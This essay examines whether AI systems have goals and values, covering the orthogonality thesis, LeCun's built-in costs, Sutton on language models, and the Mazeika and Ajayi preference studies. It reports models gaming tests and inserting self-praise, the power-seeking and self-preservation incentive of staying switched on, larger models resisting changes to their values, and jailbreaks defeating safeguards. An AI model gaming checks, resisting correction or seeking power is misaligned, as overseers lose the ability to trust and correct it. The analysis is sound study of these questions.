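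Someone who saw only the frying pan couldn't tell the competitor from the overconfident parent. AI developers have the same problem when a system does something harmful. Bad values and bad predictions can produce the same act, but they need different remedies.

Richens and colleagues point out that if you know any two of an agent's goal, world model and policy, you can often work out the third. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, and their theorem derives the model from the policy and the goals. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the policy and the model.

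Inferring a goal usually requires seeing choices in several situations. If an excellent dinner counts as 10 and a burnt one as 0, the first parent's decision to bake shows only that a decent dinner is worth more than about 7.4. If the same parent chooses to fry when a better pan means frying works 90% of the time, a decent dinner must also be worth less than about 9.5. Richens and colleagues cite a result that an observer can fully determine an agent's reward only by knowing its best policy in several environments.

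### Are goals part of intelligence?

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but can't work out what to want by reason alone. In the essay that Aaronson published, Pinker used this point to argue that goals have to come from outside the system. He added that natural selection gave humans several goals at once, including comfort, curiosity, status and the well-being of loved ones, which people have to trade off.

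Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, developed a similar idea into the *orthogonality thesis* in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. His best-known example is a superintelligence that aims only to make paperclips. The word "almost" allows for minds that are too simple for some goals, such as a thermostat, which can't aim to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

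Successful fraudsters are often very good at predicting what people consider right, so a system's ability to predict this doesn't guarantee that it will act accordingly. The objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is right and act on it assumes that understanding a moral truth makes any agent care about it, which nobody has shown for every possible agent.

The thesis is only about what is possible, though, not about which goals a particular way of building AI will tend to produce. Training on human writing may make some goals far more likely than making paperclips.

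Pinker and Bostrom both start from the idea that an intelligent machine need not have human motives, but they draw opposite conclusions. Pinker thinks people extrapolate too freely from humans when they expect an intelligent tool to develop a lust for domination. Bostrom argues that an AI could seek power without any such lust, because staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal. For example, a robot can't deliver butter if someone has unplugged it. Bostrom's logic is right, although the incentive is weak for a small task that takes only two minutes.

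Other researchers reject the separation between goals and intelligence. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment "on its own behalf". On this view, drives such as curiosity and self-preservation are as essential to a general intelligence as perception is.

This makes values part of general intelligence by definition. Minai's main evidence is that animals, the only general intelligences we know, all have drives. But evolution would have given animals drives whether or not intelligence requires them, because animals that didn't try to survive left fewer descendants.

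Minai also argues that a machine without its own goals would be useless. Even a robot waiter would meet situations its owner never imagined, and nobody can state a goal so completely that it rules out every harmful way of reaching it. This shows that the waiter must choose its own sub-goals, such as fetching a cloth when someone spills a drink, but not that it needs any ultimate purpose beyond serving the customers.

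The practical part of Minai's argument is stronger. An agent's values may change if it keeps learning, and the independence and creativity that make it useful also make it harder to control. Minai therefore thinks the best we can hope for is "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, using a thought experiment about an automated car factory. A person presses a button and the robots build a car. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts. Calderonio argues that the robots didn't decide to adapt, because they only carried out a program that people had designed and started.

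That is a good reason to hold people responsible for the car. But the robots still ranked a car with a makeshift part above an unfinished one, and this ranking guided what they did after someone pressed the button. They therefore had values in the broad sense used here, even though those values came from someone else.

Calderonio also quotes a 2022 definition by Roli and colleagues, under which a truly general AI would have to identify and refine its goals without human intervention. AGI in the default sense doesn't require this. It must be able to pursue a very wide range of goals, but its users can supply them.

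### LeCun's built-in costs

LeCun agrees that an agent needs values, and he wants engineers to build them in. The cost module in his 2022 design has two parts. The *intrinsic cost*, which training can't change, measures how uncomfortable the agent's present state is. The *critic* learns to predict future intrinsic costs. For example, a robot's intrinsic cost might rise as its battery runs down. Its critic would learn that walking away from the charger with a nearly empty battery leads to discomfort later, so the robot would recharge first.

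In this design, values are a separate input. Engineers could keep the same perception and world model, change the intrinsic cost, and get an agent that behaves very differently. That would help with safety, because they could read the rule they had written, even if they couldn't foresee all its effects.

It is difficult to write a rule for what should make an agent feel good. LeCun's paper suggests that an agent could feel good when it has plenty of energy and when it perceives joy in people nearby. A battery gauge can measure energy, but no sensor measures joy, so the agent has to use learned perception to infer it from faces, voices and circumstances. If its joy detector responds mainly to smiles, the agent could make itself feel good by looking at pictures of smiling people.

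Evolution solved a similar problem, and nobody knows how. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, discussed this with Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview. He can easily imagine how genes make people want food that smells good, because smell is a chemical signal. But people also care about their social standing, which the brain can recognise only after a great deal of processing.

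Sutskever considered whether genes might make people care about whatever happens at a fixed location in the brain. He rejected it because in some people who lost half of their brain in childhood, the usual regions all moved to the other half. Human social desires therefore show that a learning system can have complicated built-in values, but they don't yet give LeCun a method for building such values.

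### Do language models have goals?

Richard Sutton thinks LLMs lack real goals. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he called having a goal "the essence of intelligence". He argued that predicting the next token doesn't count as a goal because the prediction doesn't influence what comes next.

He is right about pretraining. A network learning to predict a novel can't change the ending. It also learns from people with every kind of goal. It has to predict the speeches of both the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, so consistently taking one side would increase its loss. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, describe a common view that this makes an LLM a superposition of billions of possible characters, with no stable identity of its own.

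Later training makes some of those characters much more likely than others. Patel objected that a model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton answered that mathematics is different, because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions but has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. He conceded, however, that such systems are "in some way given that goal to find the proof".

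This concession matters more now. Moonshot used reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, and much of today's training lets agents act and observe the results. It is hard to argue that a model trained this way has no goals, though Sutton could still object that it stops learning from surprises once training ends.

A better worry is that training may give a model a different goal from the one its developers intended. Suppose a model's programs pass an automatic check 60% of the time when it tries to solve the problem, and 90% of the time when it writes code that only recognises the tests. If each pass earns one point, honest attempts average 0.6 points and cheating averages 0.9, so reinforcement learning makes cheating more likely. Alibaba's simulator similarly learned to put praise for itself in its predictions.

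Sutton's own design for an agent has four parts. Perception works out the current situation, a world model predicts the effects of actions, a policy chooses which action to take, and a value function estimates how well things are going. In chess, the only reward might come at the end of the game. But if capturing a piece raises the value function's estimate of the chance of winning from 50% to 62%, the agent can use that rise to reinforce the capture immediately. Sutton developed this method, which he calls temporal difference learning.

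A value function predicts reward, but something else has to determine what earns reward. When Patel asked what a general agent should be rewarded for, Sutton replied, "The reward function is arbitrary." A chess program could be rewarded for winning and a squirrel for getting nuts, though he would also reward an agent for understanding its environment better. Sutton therefore treats having a goal as part of intelligence but leaves the choice of goal to someone else, which is close to Pinker's view.

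One reader of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* objected in the comments that an intelligent agent's goals needn't be its own, because we can easily conceive of an intelligent servant. Another argued that a system trained only to reduce its prediction errors can still be intelligent and learn powerful abstractions. That is probably true, and LLMs are the best evidence for it, but the system would still need some way to rank outcomes in order to choose an action using what it had learned.

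### The patient who couldn't choose

Sutskever suspects that emotions give people something that current AI lacks. He told Patel about a person who stopped feeling emotion after a stroke or an accident. The person stayed articulate and did well on tests, but took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions shape people's value function in ways that evolution hard-wired, and that people may need this to act effectively.

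He didn't name the patient, but the story closely resembles the case of EVR, which the neurologist Antonio Damasio helped make famous. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* reports that EVR's brain damage followed an operation to remove a large tumour. Afterwards his intellect and memory were above average, according to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*.

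But EVR had trouble making decisions. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023) recount in *Economic and social values in the brain* that he could spend hours deciding where to eat. He compared menus and seating plans, drove to each restaurant to see how busy it was, and still couldn't choose. He also ignored warnings from family and friends, put all his savings into a business with a man of questionable reputation, and went bankrupt.

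So Sutskever's story is roughly right about one patient. Damasio explained such cases with the *somatic marker hypothesis*, the idea that bodily feelings help people decide by marking options as good or bad. Much of the evidence came from the Iowa gambling task, in which players choose cards from four decks. Two decks offer big gains but even bigger losses, while the other two offer small gains that add up to a profit.

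Researchers dispute what the game shows. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* lists several objections, including that players may find the good decks by reasoning and that their emotions may come after their choices. Damasio's defenders reply that other kinds of data support the hypothesis. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* finds overwhelming evidence against the body having an important role in producing emotional feelings.

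Studies of groups of patients show less dramatic effects than EVR's case. Messimeris and colleagues reviewed studies of damage to the same general region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and concluded that these patients can still make decisions readily. In a gambling task, the patients found winning money as pleasant as other people did. Their preferences varied more from one occasion to the next, but mostly weren't circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

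The patients had more consistent trouble updating their values. In one experiment, they kept choosing signals associated with a food after they had eaten their fill of it. The region therefore seems to help keep people's values stable and up to date, but people can lose much of it and still prefer one thing to another.

This is weak support for the idea that an AI needs something like emotions to choose. Sutskever also made a more modest claim in the interview, that developers can do everything without a value function that they can do with one, just more slowly. If emotions are a value function in this sense, they make learning more efficient but don't explain where the goals come from.

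### Do larger models have more consistent values?

An LLM may choose as if it had a number for how much it values each outcome, even though nobody gives it those numbers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, and presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

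They then looked for a set of values that would explain the answers. In their method, each outcome has a bell curve of possible values, with an average μ and a spread σ, and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If *x* has an average of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time.

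Larger models' answers fitted this pattern better. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models also came closer to the rule at the start of this section. The value they gave to a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was nearer to the average value of its possible results.

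The values also had some influence on answers to open questions. When the researchers asked questions such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many options, but the fitted values still failed to predict a large share of the answers.

Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The exact rates are uncertain because Mazeika and colleagues inferred them by fitting curves to many separate choices, and the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly. Still, no developer would have chosen these rates deliberately.

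Ajayi and colleagues doubt that the values are as coherent as they look, because it is fairly easy to find numbers that fit a fixed set of choices. They took statements from the earlier study and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. A model that prefers a statement to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of the statement to that alternative. After checking the quality of the versions, they compared 100 of these sets of versions with 30 other statements and counted how often a model's preference never fell as the statement improved.

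| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4, the largest | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test is strict because one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. If the six steps were independent and equally likely to go wrong, a score of 58.6% would mean each step went wrong only about 9% of the time. A model whose preferences are mostly sensible could therefore score badly.

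But strictness can't explain why the largest model did worse than the middle one, both with and without reasoning. Mazeika and colleagues' finding that values become more coherent with scale may hold for widely different outcomes but not for closely related ones. Letting the models reason helped more than making them bigger, which suggests that some of the inconsistency comes from answering too quickly.

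Other evidence of instability is weaker. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered mathematics problems consistently, but changed their answers to more than half of the questions in a subjective task when asked five times. That task, predicting the emoji that belongs with a tweet, has little to do with values. Also, even a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would change its answer at least once in five tries on more than half of the questions.

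*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models' answers to political and personality questionnaires shifted when researchers changed the language, the order of the questions or the format of the answers. A single questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do in a different setting. These shifts don't prove that models have no values, since people's answers also depend on wording.

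### Do trained values carry over?

Developers try to give models particular values through further training, and it matters whether those values persist in new situations. Mazeika and colleagues used US census data to create profiles for a simulated citizens' assembly, then trained a model to share the simulated citizens' preferences. They reported that the model became less politically biased, including in scenarios that weren't part of the training.

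But their evidence comes mainly from asking models what they prefer. Even the largest models often failed to name their highest-valued option when asked open questions, so a model that states better preferences may not always act on them.

Minai expects values trained in this way to be superficial. Developers first build a highly capable model from huge amounts of data and only then teach it to behave, which Minai compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. Users can sometimes get round this training with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Minai would instead teach values in stages from the beginning, as parents do with children.

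Jailbreaks are good evidence that trained values can fail in unusual situations. The case for teaching values earlier is weaker, because it rests largely on an analogy with children, and Minai accepts that even deeply embedded values could fail under stress or bad influence.

Sutskever thinks the trouble may be one example of a wider weakness in current models, which generalise much worse than people. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a gifted student who practised for 100. A model trained on thousands of ethical dilemmas could likewise learn to handle those well but behave badly in a situation that resembles none of them.

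If that is right, an AI that generalised better might also keep its trained values more reliably, though Sutskever treats this as an open question. This possibility is probably the best reason to hope that capability and good values will improve together. But such an AI could carry bad values into new situations just as reliably, including a habit of cheating learned from a badly designed test.

### Does capability bring good values?

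Many people hope that AI will acquire suitable values as it becomes more capable. This hope has some basis, because a model that learns from human writing learns what people approve of. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values became more similar as the models got larger, probably because they had trained on much of the same text. They also found that larger models gave lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI holds coercive power.

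The rest of the evidence is less reassuring. The larger models in the same study were also less favourable to having their values changed, which could make mistakes harder to correct. GPT-4o valued lives unequally despite being one of the more capable models of its time. In Ajayi and colleagues' tests, the largest model wasn't the most consistent. They also point out that to be trusted, an agent needs values that are reasonable as well as consistent.

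We also shouldn't expect better predictions to improve an agent's values. Correcting the overconfident parent's belief about frying makes the children more likely to get dinner. But if a saboteur wants the fish burnt and wrongly thinks baking is riskier, correcting that belief leads the saboteur to fry it instead, which raises the chance of a burnt dinner from 5% to 30%.

The default definition of AGI requires performance on cognitive tasks but no particular values. A company could meet it with a system that had admirable values, terrible ones or values that shifted with the wording of a question. The experiment with the simulated citizens' assembly suggests that developers can influence which of these they get, but they have to train for it deliberately and then test the system in situations the training didn't cover.
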